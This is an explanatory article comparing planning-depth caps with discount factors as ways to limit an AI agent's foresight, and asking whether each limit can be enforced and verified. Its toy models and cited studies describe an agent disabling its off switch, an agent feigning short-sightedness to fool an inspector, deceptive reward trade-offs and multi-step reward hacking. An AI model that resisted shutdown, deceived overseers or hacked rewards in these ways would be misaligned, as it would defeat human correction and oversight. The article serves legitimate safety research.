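# Planning-depth caps and discount factors: which limit on an AI's foresight can be enforced and checked

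## Short-sighted planning: depth caps and discount factors

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. Engineers partly decide how much the distant future counts in those choices, and they have two standard ways to limit it. A *depth cap*, set when the system runs, limits how many future steps its planner may examine before each action. A *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. Developers normally set it during training.

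Engineers adopted depth caps and discount factors for convenience. A cap limits how much computation a search needs, and a discount factor keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. Some safety researchers have since proposed short-sightedness as a safeguard, arguing that a system that plans only a little way ahead should have less reason to scheme against the people who run it. How well this safeguard works depends on how easily someone can remove the limit and whether anyone besides the developer can verify that it is in place.

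### The parts of a planning agent

A chess program illustrates the terms used in this section. The *state* is the position on the board, and an *action* is a legal move. The *reward* is a number that the program receives from its environment. In chess it is zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A *policy* is the rule by which the program picks a move in each position. The *value function* of a policy gives the total reward to expect from each position onward, which in chess is the expected result of the game. To plan, the program also needs a *world model*, which predicts what follows from an action. In chess, the rules determine the position after each move, and the program can predict the opponent's replies by assuming that the opponent plays as it does.

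AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines these parts as many later systems do. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a single neural network that takes a position and returns an expected result and a probability for each move. The search uses the probabilities to focus on promising branches, and where it stops before the end of the game, it uses the expected result instead of playing on. An *evaluator* is a learned component that scores states or proposes moves for the planner, and a *leaf value* is its score at a point where the search stops. AlphaZero works from the known rules of chess, while its successor, MuZero, also learns its world model.

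### The two objectives

A planner with a depth cap usually works by *receding-horizon planning*: it plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first step of the best plan, observes the new state and plans again. With a cap of H steps it looks for the actions that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} r_{t+k} \;+\; V(s_{t+H})\right]$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward k steps from now, $V(s_{t+H})$ is the leaf value of the state where the search stops, and 𝔼 is the average over whatever is uncertain. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this scheme to the control-engineering folklore of the 1960s and 1970s and to early uses in running chemical plants.

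Planners stop at H to limit computation. If each side in a chess game has about 30 legal moves, and a step is one move plus the reply, each step multiplies the number of continuations by about 900. A full search four steps deep would cover more than 650 billion continuations. Real programs skip most of these, but the number they search still grows exponentially with depth.

A depth cap limits how far the planner searches, but it limits how far ahead rewards count only if the designer also sets the leaf value to zero or trains the evaluator to ignore the distant future. Chess gives no reward until the game ends, so a program with a four-step cap and no leaf value would score every move the same unless the game might finish within four steps. With an evaluator trained on the results of whole games, the same program will give up a piece now for an advantage that matters thirty moves later.

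A discount factor has no stopping point. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k}\right]$$

so that a reward loses weight steadily as it recedes. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is completely *myopic*. There is another way to read the same number, which *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) spells out: an agent with discount factor γ behaves as if, at every step, it had a chance of 1−γ of dropping permanently into a state with no reward. At γ = 0.99 that is a 1% risk of "death" per step.

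The usual rough measure of how far ahead rewards matter to such an agent is its *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ). A γ of 0.9 gives about 10 steps and a γ of 0.99 about 100. The horizon in seconds or hours depends on the length of a step. For a robot that acts ten times a second, a γ of 0.95 gives about 20 steps, or two seconds.

Rewards beyond the shorthand horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, those after the tenth step carry about 35% of the total weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the effective horizon more strictly, as the number of steps after which all the remaining reward can change the agent's (suitably rescaled) total by no more than a chosen tolerance. If rewards never exceed 1 and the tolerance is 1%, the horizon is 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. A large enough reward can matter from even further away. A hard cap with no leaf value, by contrast, ignores a reward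 even one step past the cap, however large it is.

### Where each limit sits

In the chess program, the depth cap is a number in the code that runs the search, not in the neural network. Whoever runs the program can raise the cap from 4 to 6 and restart it. The deeper search will use the same network but take longer.

The discount factor enters much earlier. In temporal-difference learning, a standard training method, the program revises its estimate V(s) of a state after every step, moving it a little way towards r + γV(s′): the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Over millions of updates γ leaves its mark on every estimate the network learns, and so on the moves that come to look good. Once training ends, the developer could delete γ from the configuration file and the agent would play exactly as before. Its effect lies spread through the weights, the network's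 learned parameters, and no single weight holds it. (Some planners also discount future rewards while they search. That second γ is a run-time setting, as easy to edit as a cap.)

Discount factors and depth caps are also different kinds of control. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, defines an agent's utility function as the discounted sum of its rewards, and notes that changing the discount factor γ would in theory change that function. On this view, setting a discount factor is a form of *motivation selection*, which shapes what a system is disposed to pursue, while a depth cap is a form of *capability control*, which limits what it can do. But a low γ describes how a system was trained, and *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on short-sighted agents as a route to safe AI, warns that myopic training may fail to produce myopic thinking.

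### Why a short horizon might be safer

Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown are useful for almost any goal, but they usually require giving something up now for a later benefit. An agent that gives little weight to the later benefit has less reason to do either.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works this out in a toy model. An agent with discount factor γ earns one unit of reward per step while it runs, and at each step humans may switch it off permanently with probability p. It can instead use a step to disable the switch, lose an extra C units of reward, and then run forever. Cooperating is worth 1/(1−γ(1−p)) to the agent, and resisting is worth γ/(1−γ) − C. If C is zero, resisting is worth more whenever γ exceeds 1/(1+√p). With a 1% risk of shutdown per step, this threshold is about 0.91. At γ = 0.99 and the same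 risk, the agent would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to disable the switch. At γ = 0.5 it never resists, whatever the risk, because the threshold cannot fall below one half.

The model's assumptions favor the agent, since resistance always succeeds and carries a known penalty. Even so, the threshold is lower than one might guess. A γ of 0.91 gives an effective horizon of 11 steps, while shutdown comes after a hundred steps on average. Short-sightedness helps in this model only if the horizon is very short, and Saklakov adds that an agent at γ = 0.5 might be ineffective at long-term tasks.

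The argument about resources has less support than the one about shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, across a broad class of decision problems, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjectured that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they give no extended argument for this conjecture. Lowering γ may therefore address a danger that nobody has yet shown a high γ to cause.

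A deceptive agent, like one that resists shutdown, gives up reward now for more later. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this tradeoff with a button that yields +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only present reward should press it. The post also describes agents that would refrain for odd reasons. One might reason that its earlier selves decide as it does, so if it refrains, it can expect that they did too, which would have spared it the −10. Another might be unsure which episode it is in. Because of cases like these, myopia is an imperfect guarantee even for an agent that counts only present reward.

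### Holtman's short-horizon agent

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposed the depth cap as a safety feature for hypothetical machines with human-level general intelligence. In this design, the agent acts and gathers observations in a learning world, and works out what to do next in a planning world, a model that its computer builds afresh at every step. Designers ordinarily make the planning world as accurate as they can, but Holtman deliberately makes it inaccurate. The planning world of the "short time horizon agent" ends after N steps, while the agent itself goes on acting indefinitely. The agent gives no score to anything after step N, which amounts to a leaf value of zero. The cap limits only how far ahead the agent plans, and a separate interlock in the same paper stops an agent once it has run for a set time.

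Holtman lists three benefits of capping an agent's planning at N steps. The agent will never start a plan that invests in new capabilities that pay off only after N steps, so overseers can more easily interpret its actions and foresee bad outcomes. Mistakes in the reward function about events in the far future do not immediately affect safety. And if humans ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

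The proposal has never been the centre of Holtman's work. In *Graphical World Models, Counterfactuals and Machine Learning*, a post on the same design, Holtman called the safety gains "somewhat underwhelming" and promised more interesting mechanisms in later posts. Holtman also noted that the agent is awkward to build with Q-learning, a common method that stores one number for each pair of state and action. A depth cap needs a system that plans explicitly, but Q-learning has no search to cut off at step N because each stored number already includes all future reward.

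A commenter on the post also objected that people do not plan in equal steps. "Go to the store" is one item in a plan but covers an unpredictable number of small movements. Holtman suggested making the basic step very short, say a millisecond, and having the agent learn where each larger chunk of action leads, how much reward it gathers and how long it takes. The planner can then add up the estimated durations and stop at approximately N, although some of the futures it considers will run a little over. The method fails if the system cannot learn durations.

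N is also hard to choose. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a post on short-sighted decision-making, predicts that a fixed planning horizon would help but finds no good way to set its length. The choice gets harder as systems become more capable, because a more capable system can do more damage in the same hour. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which considers limited planning horizons among other design choices, reports that researchers had not tried most of these methods on frontier systems. The notable exception was a form of *myopic training*, which updates a model only on immediate or near-term reward. In this case, the reward was an overseer's approval of the model's steps.

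### Enforceable and verifiable

To serve as a safeguard, any such limit must be both enforceable and verifiable. It is *enforceable* if it stays in force even when people or a system have reason to remove it. It is *verifiable* if an outsider can confirm that it is in force without relying on the developer's word. A limit can have one property without the other, as is the case with depth caps and discount factors.

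An inspector with access to the running chess program can read its depth cap, H, and can log the positions the search visits to confirm that none lies more than H steps away. The log covers only the explicit planner, so it would not show look-ahead inside the neural network (*hidden search*). The check also holds only for the day of the inspection, because an operator who wants stronger play can raise the cap afterward. Where the software is public, nobody can stop them. Anyone can download Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, and rewrite its search code without retraining anything.

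A low discount factor is hard to remove and hard to confirm. Suppose a developer trains an agent at γ = 0.5 and passes it to a *deployer*, a person or organisation that runs a model someone else trained. A deployer who wants more foresight has no setting to change. They would have to build a new planner around the model or train it further. Further training takes data, computing power and some skill, which makes the limit harder to remove but doesn't prevent it.

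The inspector is in no better position than the deployer. A configuration file that reads "γ = 0.5" proves little, since the developer could have written it after training, and looking at the weights of two networks doesn't show which was trained at 0.5 and which at 0.99. The inspector has to infer the agent's patience from its behaviour, for example by offering it a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later. But an agent with something to gain from seeming short-sighted could take the small reward even if it is patient.

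## How the two limits change an agent's choices

A single choice is enough to tell a planning cap of five steps from a discount factor of 0.8, even though both suggest a horizon of about five steps.

### A prize at step 8

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or start a project that pays nothing until step 8 and then pays R. It cannot do both. Leaf values are zero, so a capped agent gives no weight to anything past its cap. (The cap here counts the steps after the present one, so a cap of 8 just takes in step 8. The formula for H in the previous section counts the present step too, and would call this a cap of 9.)

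With a cap of 5, the agent compares 1 with 0 and takes the 1, however large R is. An agent with γ = 0.7 and no cap multiplies R by 0.7⁸, or about 0.058, and starts the project once R exceeds about 17. Although its effective horizon is only 3.3 steps, a large enough reward beyond that horizon can still change its choice.

If the cap is raised to 8, the project is worth the full R to the capped agent, because the agent does not discount inside its window. It therefore starts the project for any R above 1.

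| Limit | Value of the project | The agent starts it if |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 5 | 0 | never |
| Cap of 7 | 0 | never |
| Cap of 8 | R | R > 1 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.004R | R > 256 |
| γ = 0.7 | 0.058R | R > 17 |
| γ = 0.75 | 0.10R | R > 10 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.43R | R > 2.3 |

Choosing a safe cap therefore requires knowing how many steps the quickest dangerous project takes, while choosing a safe discount factor also requires knowing its reward. As γ rises, the reward needed to make the agent pursue the project shrinks gradually, so a tester who tries several values can see the trend. Raising a cap gives no such warning, because tests at 5, 6 and 7 would all show the agent ignoring the project even if it would pursue it at 8.

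A safe cap can also become unsafe without anyone changing it. If the agent improves enough to finish the project in five steps, then under a cap of 5 it starts for any R above 1. At γ = 0.7, the same improvement lowers the threshold from 17 to about 6. Uncertainty weakens a cap too. An agent that sees a 1% chance of a payout within five steps values the project at 0.01R and starts it once R exceeds 100. A cap rules out a project at every R only if the agent's world model assigns zero probability to a payout within the cap.

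An agent with a planning-depth cap ignores penalties past the cap as well as rewards. If an action earns a reward of 1 now but does damage worth −1,000 at step 8, an agent with a cap of 5 takes the action, even though its reward function penalises the damage correctly. An agent with γ = 0.7 counts the damage as −58 and refuses. Holtman valued the cut-off for hiding the reward function's errors about the far future, but it also hides far-future outcomes that the function scores correctly.

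*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in agents that stop collecting rewards when a budget runs out. In one example, an AI assistant has one answer left to give, and the user's remaining goodwill is 10. A moderately detailed answer gains 10 with 90% probability and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed one gains 10 with 95% probability and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. But the conversation ends when goodwill reaches zero, so the assistant can never lose more than 10. With losses limited to 10, the averages become 8 and 9, so the assistant picks the very detailed answer despite the risk of −100. Although the cut-off comes from an empty budget rather than a planning cap, in both cases the agent leaves a real loss out of its calculation.

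### Why no discount factor reproduces a cap

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove the general point in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They model how people cross a road or overtake on a highway in a simulator. Some earlier work had represented how far ahead people plan by fitting a discount rate, and Kim, Jeong and colleagues asked whether a discount rate could express a cut-off at all.

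Their Proposition 1 concerns any set of weights that gives some weight to the present reward and zero to every reward h or more steps away. No discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1 can produce those weights, even if all the rewards are also rescaled, because γᵏ is above zero for every k and the truncated weights are exactly zero from h onward. The proposition does not cover γ = 0, which describes the same agent as a cap that admits only the present reward.

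The proposition is about weights, but different weights can lead to the same choices. If the agent knows that no project's reward exceeds 100, then γ = 0.5 rules out the project at step 8 as firmly as a cap of 5 does. The practical difference between the two limits depends on how large a reward the agent thinks it might get. It also depends on whether anything replaces the rewards that the cap leaves out. Kim and colleagues' planners add a learned estimate of the value past step h, and if that estimate were exact, changing h would not change an action's expected score.

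Truncation described people's choices fairly well. A model that mixes several planning depths according to the situation predicted 65% of pedestrians' choices in episodes kept out of training, compared with 55% for a standard model with no cut-off. The main comparison did not include a model with a steeper discount, so it cannot show whether people truncate or discount heavily.

### How deep a cap must be to stop mattering

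Many planners use both limits. An agent with γ = 0.99 still has to stop searching somewhere, and its designer will want to know how much it loses by stopping after H rewards. If no single reward exceeds R_max, everything from step H onward can add up to at most

$$\sum_{k=H}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{\max} \;=\; \frac{\gamma^{H} R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

To keep this below 0.1 when R_max is 1, H must be 44 at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99. Those depths are about four and seven times the effective horizons. (The earlier figure of 459 steps at γ = 0.99 allowed an error of 1, not 0.1.)

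In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) use this bound to set the depth of a planner, and call that part of their argument "easy and standard". They wanted to plan in worlds with too many states to list. From the current state, their algorithm tries each action several times in a simulator, then repeats this from every state it reaches, down to depth H. It assigns a value of zero to the states at depth H, then works back to the start, averaging over the samples of each action and keeping the best action at each state. Its running time does not depend on the number of states in the world, but grows exponentially with H.

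Guaranteeing that the resulting agent is close to optimal requires an even deeper search, because the tree is only a sample and small errors in each decision add up. With the same figures as before, their main theorem requires 101 steps at γ = 0.9 and 1,742 at γ = 0.99. Practical planners stop much sooner, and many use a learned leaf value to estimate the rest. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) includes such a value in its version of the same algorithm but sets it to zero by default.

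A safety designer can use the bound to find out which of the two limits is mainly responsible for an agent's short-sightedness. With γ = 0.9, a cap of 50 and rewards no larger than 1, removing the cap would change the value of any plan by at most about 0.05, so the cap has almost no effect. With γ = 0.99 and a cap of 5, rewards past the cap carry 95% of the total discount weight. The cap then causes nearly all of the short-sightedness, and removing it would make the agent patient.

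Both conclusions depend on knowing R_max, the largest possible reward. Each tenfold increase in R_max adds about 22 steps to the required depth at γ = 0.9 and about 229 at γ = 0.99.

### Plans that change as prizes come into view

A receding-horizon planner moves its window forward each time it replans, so a prize beyond the window at one step can fall inside it at the next. In the project example, suppose the offer of 1 comes at step 3 instead of now, and the agent must then choose between the 1 and a prize of R at step 8. At step 0, an agent with a cap of 5 can consider the 1 but not the prize, so it plans to take the 1. At step 3, the prize is five steps away, within the cap, so the agent switches to the prize if R is above 1.

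The agent with γ = 0.7 does not change its preference in this way. At step 0, it values the 1 at 0.343 and the prize at 0.058R. At step 3, it values them at 1 and 0.168R. Both values have grown by the same factor, so the agent prefers the prize when R exceeds about 6, whichever step it judges from.

Economists call the capped agent's reversal *time inconsistency*, and people show it too. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if the weights it uses at each later time are a rescaled copy of the weights it began with. When weights depend only on how far off a reward is, exponential discounting is the only scheme that meets this condition, as the economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955 for a continuous-time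 model. A sliding cap fails because a reward's weight jumps from zero to one when the reward enters the window.

Lattimore and Hutter also describe an agent that can collect a single reward at a time of its choosing. The reward grows the longer the agent waits, from 1/2 at once to 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. An agent that counts only the present and next rewards decides to wait one step for the 2/3. When that step comes, 3/4 is available one step later, so it waits again. It waits forever and earns nothing. An exponential discounter stops waiting once the discount for another step outweighs the growth in the reward. At γ = 0.9, it waits two steps and takes the 3/4.

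A cap can instead be tied to a date. An agent that counts every reward up to step 100 and none afterwards has no reason to revise its plans, because every reward it counts later is one it already counted at the start. However, someone must fix the agent's lifetime in advance, and the cap is no safeguard early on, since at step 0 the agent looks a hundred steps ahead.

In practice, serious trouble of this kind seems rare. Game-playing programs have long used fixed-depth search, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that they avoid the problem because few games reward endless postponement. They also prove that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses little, so capping an exponential discounter's planning at a great enough depth does little harm. That result doesn't extend to a cap short enough to act as a safeguard, because such a cap has to remove rewards that would otherwise have changed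 the agent's choices.

The revisions undercut Holtman's hope that a short horizon would make an agent's actions easier to foresee, because the plan an overseer reads at step 0 is a poor guide to what the agent does at step 3. A capped agent will also finish projects that it would never start. If a person or another program carries out the first three steps of the project that yields its reward at step 8, the agent with a cap of 5 will do the remaining five.

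An agent that understands its own inconsistency is even harder to predict. Lattimore and Hutter treat its later selves as opponents in a game, and note that it may gain by giving up some reward to commit itself to a plan. In the waiting example, this game has two stable patterns of play with different rewards, and the theory does not determine which one the agent would follow.

### When a shorter horizon works better

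Developers have their own reasons to keep planning horizons short. A world model makes small errors, and these compound when a planner bases each prediction on the last, so predictions past some depth are mostly error.

*HaM-World* (2026), which trains planners for simulated robots, tests this directly. It varies only how many steps ahead the planner searches, without retraining it. The best depth on each of the four tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, scores on three of the tasks were 9%, 16% and 86% lower than at the standard setting of 6, although planning took more than three times as long. The largest drop, from 254 to 36, was on a task in which a robotic finger spins an object.

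This is good evidence that a shallow search can be the best one, but weaker evidence that developers would accept a strict cap. The planner uses γ = 0.99, so the first six steps carry only about 6% of the total discounted weight. The search stops at step 6, but a learned leaf value still accounts for later rewards. If the leaf values were set to zero, the same six-step search might perform much worse.

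How far an agent should search depends on how good its model is. *Certified World Models* (2026) computes the distance over which a model's predictions stay reliable and finds that the best planning depth is about half that distance. In one version of the model, searching 41 steps ahead worked best, searching the full reliable distance of 82 steps did slightly worse, and searching beyond it failed. Even with perfect predictions, planning further ahead eventually stops helping. For a battery that buys and sells electricity, *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) describes profit that rises with the length of the planning window and then levels off, after which a longer window only adds computation.

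Lower discount factors can help for a related reason. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) split the loss from planning with an imperfect model into *bias*, which comes from neglecting later rewards, and *variance*, which comes from trusting a faulty model. A world with finitely many states and actions also has a *Blackwell discount factor*, a value of γ above which raising it further no longer changes the best policy. Raising γ past that point doesn't reduce bias and exposes the agent to more of the model's errors.

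A training experiment used CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It compared five discount factors from 0 to 0.98, with ten agents trained at each, under three levels of sensor noise. With clean sensors, the agents with the highest discount factor did best. With moderate noise, some agents with lower discount factors overtook them. With heavy noise, the agents could not learn the task at any discount factor.

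The evidence on language models is thinner. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tested how well models could predict the next one, two or three actions in a task, and every model became less accurate as the number of actions rose. The models included GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 series, which newer systems have since overtaken. Predicting three actions is also harder than predicting one, so the result does not show that an agent would do better work by planning less far ahead.

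A developer who follows this evidence will choose the horizon that performs best, which may not be safe. The best horizon also lengthens as the agent's model of its environment improves. In *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) derive a bound on the loss of agents that misjudge outside influences, such as the arrival of patients at a hospital. The part of the loss due to the faulty model is zero at γ = 0 and grows with γ, but it shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, which reduces the benefit of a short horizon.

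## What training with a low discount factor instils

A developer who wants a short-sighted agent can train it at γ = 0.5. The agent will be indifferent to the distant future only if the algorithm optimises the objective that γ describes and the agent learns to pursue that objective and nothing longer-term. Researchers have found that either condition can fail.

### The missing discount term

Many reinforcement-learning systems use *policy gradient* methods, which repeatedly nudge a policy's parameters in the direction that most increases expected reward. For the discounted objective, that direction is

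$$\nabla J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and the gradient of its logarithm is the change in parameters that makes the action more likely. Q_γ(s, a) is the expected discounted reward after that action. The discount factor appears twice. Inside Q_γ, it shrinks the rewards that follow an action. The outer γᵗ gives the whole decision less influence the later the agent makes it in the episode. At γ = 0.9, a decision at step 50 has about 0.5% of the influence of the first one.

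Nota and Thomas (2019) point out in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that common implementations keep the inner discount and drop the outer one. They reviewed eight algorithms from a popular software library, including the widely used PPO, and all eight omit the outer term. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentions the omission, and two make false claims about which gradient their updates follow.

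A practical reason to leave out the outer term is that, when γ is low, it gives later decisions so little weight that the agent learns little from them. At γ = 0 the term is zero for every step after the first, so the agent would learn only from the opening move of each episode. Safety researchers who propose myopic training want every action, early or late, to be judged by its immediate reward, which requires dropping the term.

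It is harder to say what the shortened update optimises, because Nota and Thomas proved that for any γ below 1 there are environments in which it is not the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent makes up to two choices, each controlled by its own parameter. It first chooses whether to stop or go on, and if it goes on, the right second choice earns 1. If the update were a gradient, changing the second parameter would affect the first parameter's update exactly as much as changing the first would affect the second's. Because the shortened update leaves out the outer term, one of these effects is γ times the other, so the update cannot be a gradient.

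The same paper includes an example at γ = 0 with a worse outcome. An agent chooses twice between actions A and B, and a single parameter sets the probability of A on both occasions. The first time, A earns 1 and B loses 1. The second time, A loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100, while B earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. Always choosing A is best whether only the episode's first reward counts or all of them do. But the shortened update gives the two choices equal weight, and B's advantage in immediate reward in the second choice is twice A's in the first. The probability of B therefore approaches 1, and the agent's total approaches −99, when always choosing A would have earned 99.

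This result is less alarming than it looks for someone who wants a myopic agent, because the agent still gives no weight to the 100 points at stake later. It behaves like an agent that adds up its immediate rewards and has to use one rule for both choices. Dropping the outer term can make a policy bad, but in this example it does not make the policy far-sighted.

Nota and Thomas narrowed their claims in a revision of October 2026. Their theorem covers the update alone, with exact values, in tasks that end. It doesn't establish what complete algorithms such as PPO optimise, because these add other modifications. In some environments, such as those with one-step episodes, the missing term makes no difference.

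Later work has made the gap look smaller, mostly at high discount factors. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, treats the usual update as an approximation to the gradient of the *undiscounted* total and shows that the error is at most proportional to 1−γ. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, compare the same update, after rescaling, with the properly discounted gradient and get a bound that also shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ. The two results are compatible because the gradients of the two objectives point in nearly the same direction when γ is close to 1. The guarantees are weak at the low values a safety designer would choose. Nota's bound is fifty times looser at γ = 0.5 than at γ = 0.99.

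Wang and colleagues also prove that, for any γ below 1, the shortened update still reaches the best discounted policy if the policy has separate parameters for every state and episodes can begin in any state. So the problem in the example with A and B comes from using one parameter for two situations, which neural networks do all the time. An agent that cannot tell two states apart has a similar problem, and *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which leaving out the outer discount leads such an agent to a much worse result. In Wang and colleagues' small neural-network experiments, the shortened and corrected updates behaved more alike as γ rose, and at lower values the shortened update sometimes learned faster.

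A γ in a configuration file is also a poor guide to what the developer wanted. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, trained PPO on simulated robots with discount factors from 0.95 to 1. They scored the agents on total undiscounted reward, yet a γ below 1 always worked best. A lower γ made the training signal less noisy, and it also seems to have made useful features easier for the network to learn. Developers who set γ = 0.99 for these reasons may still want an agent that maximises reward over the whole episode.

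### Playing against one's past self

An agent trained only on the immediate reward of each action can still learn to act for future reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one, which it cannot observe.

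| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected at the last step** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated at the last step** | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile for a discounting agent if γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0 the agent should always defect, even though always defecting earns −1/2 per step and always cooperating earns 0. The experimenters wanted the agent to defect, because that would mean it was ignoring its future.

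Krueger and colleagues first trained a policy with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, at γ = 0. A single parameter set the policy's probability of defecting, and the policy learned to defect almost every time.

They then added population-based training, a technique for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Each agent's own updates still used γ = 0 and the rewards were the same, but agents often cooperated when the population was large and the intervals between replacements were short.

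Krueger and colleagues proposed two explanations and tested each separately. One is that selection works over a longer period than the agents' own updates, so agents that cooperated earlier have higher rewards by the time the algorithm compares them with the others. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the agents to maximise their summed reward over the last T steps. The agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1.

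A longer period cannot be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared the agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between present and past behaviour. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, so it now gets the benefit. An agent that switches to defecting among cooperators earns 1/2 for one step but −1/2 at the next, while the cooperators still earn 0. Selection on present reward can therefore favour cooperators even though cooperating always lowers present reward.

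Q-learning can go wrong in the same way without a population. At γ = 0, the version in this experiment tracked the average reward for each action and usually took the action with the higher average. If the previous action were random, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But the agent tends to repeat its previous action. Most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves and earn 0, while repeated defection earns −1/2 a step. In some runs, the two averages settled close together, at about −0.07, and the agent kept cooperating.

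In three of the five Q-learning runs shown in the main paper, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. The effect looks more fragile in the appendix, which reports 30 runs, including those five. Of the 30, 10 ended in mostly cooperative behaviour. Krueger and colleagues started every run by giving the agent an artificial memory of earning −1/2 for defecting and setting its previous action to "cooperate". Without a start like this, the agent always learned to defect. Once it had learned to cooperate, however, it continued to do so even in runs of 50,000 steps.

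The Q-learning agent ends up holding back much like the agent in *Open Problems with Myopia* that reasons about its earlier selves. It does this without reasoning, by averaging rewards that its own usual behaviour has skewed.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*. Several agents train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and rotate through the copies. An agent that cooperates then passes the benefit to whichever agent occupies that copy next, and gains no advantage over its rivals. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, and no Q-learning run ended in mostly cooperative behaviour. It worked less well when the population had ten agents and the algorithm compared them after every step. Cooperation still reached as much as 20% in that setting.

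Context swapping failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service. A recommender learned to predict which articles users would click, while its choice of top article changed both their interests and how often they came back. It could raise its accuracy by learning about its users or by making them more predictable. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the users also changed faster and their interests shifted further. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way had changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable here because the copies of the service become different over time, so what works in one may not work in another.

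These environments are tiny, and the researchers built them so that acting for the future would be advantageous. They show that the effect is possible but give little evidence of how common it is in large systems. Still, the first explanation does not depend on population-based training. A developer who trains twenty agents at γ = 0 and keeps the one with the best results after a month also selects for results over a longer period than γ covers. An inspector would therefore need to know how the developer chose between agents, as well as how each one learned, to know what a low γ has instilled.

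### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

An agent that learns only from immediate reward also has no incentive to learn useful work that is rewarded only after several steps. To address this, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), in which an overseer supplies the foresight.

The method is a defence against *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with hacks that need at least two steps, where no single step would earn the full reward. An agent might first disable a sensor, for instance, and then exploit the blind spot. Under MONA, training looks for the policy that picks, in each state s,

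$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\left[\, r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)\,\right]$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. Neither term includes future rewards, so this is training at γ = 0. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only where the overseer expects the preparation to be useful.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper identifies which *control incentives* this removes. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could do better by controlling it. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, such an incentive exists wherever a path leads from the agent's action, through the thing in question, to a reward the agent is maximising. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the present state, which affects the next state, and so on to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive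 to control all these states and rewards. Under MONA, only the current step's reward and approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control these and the present state, but nothing later.

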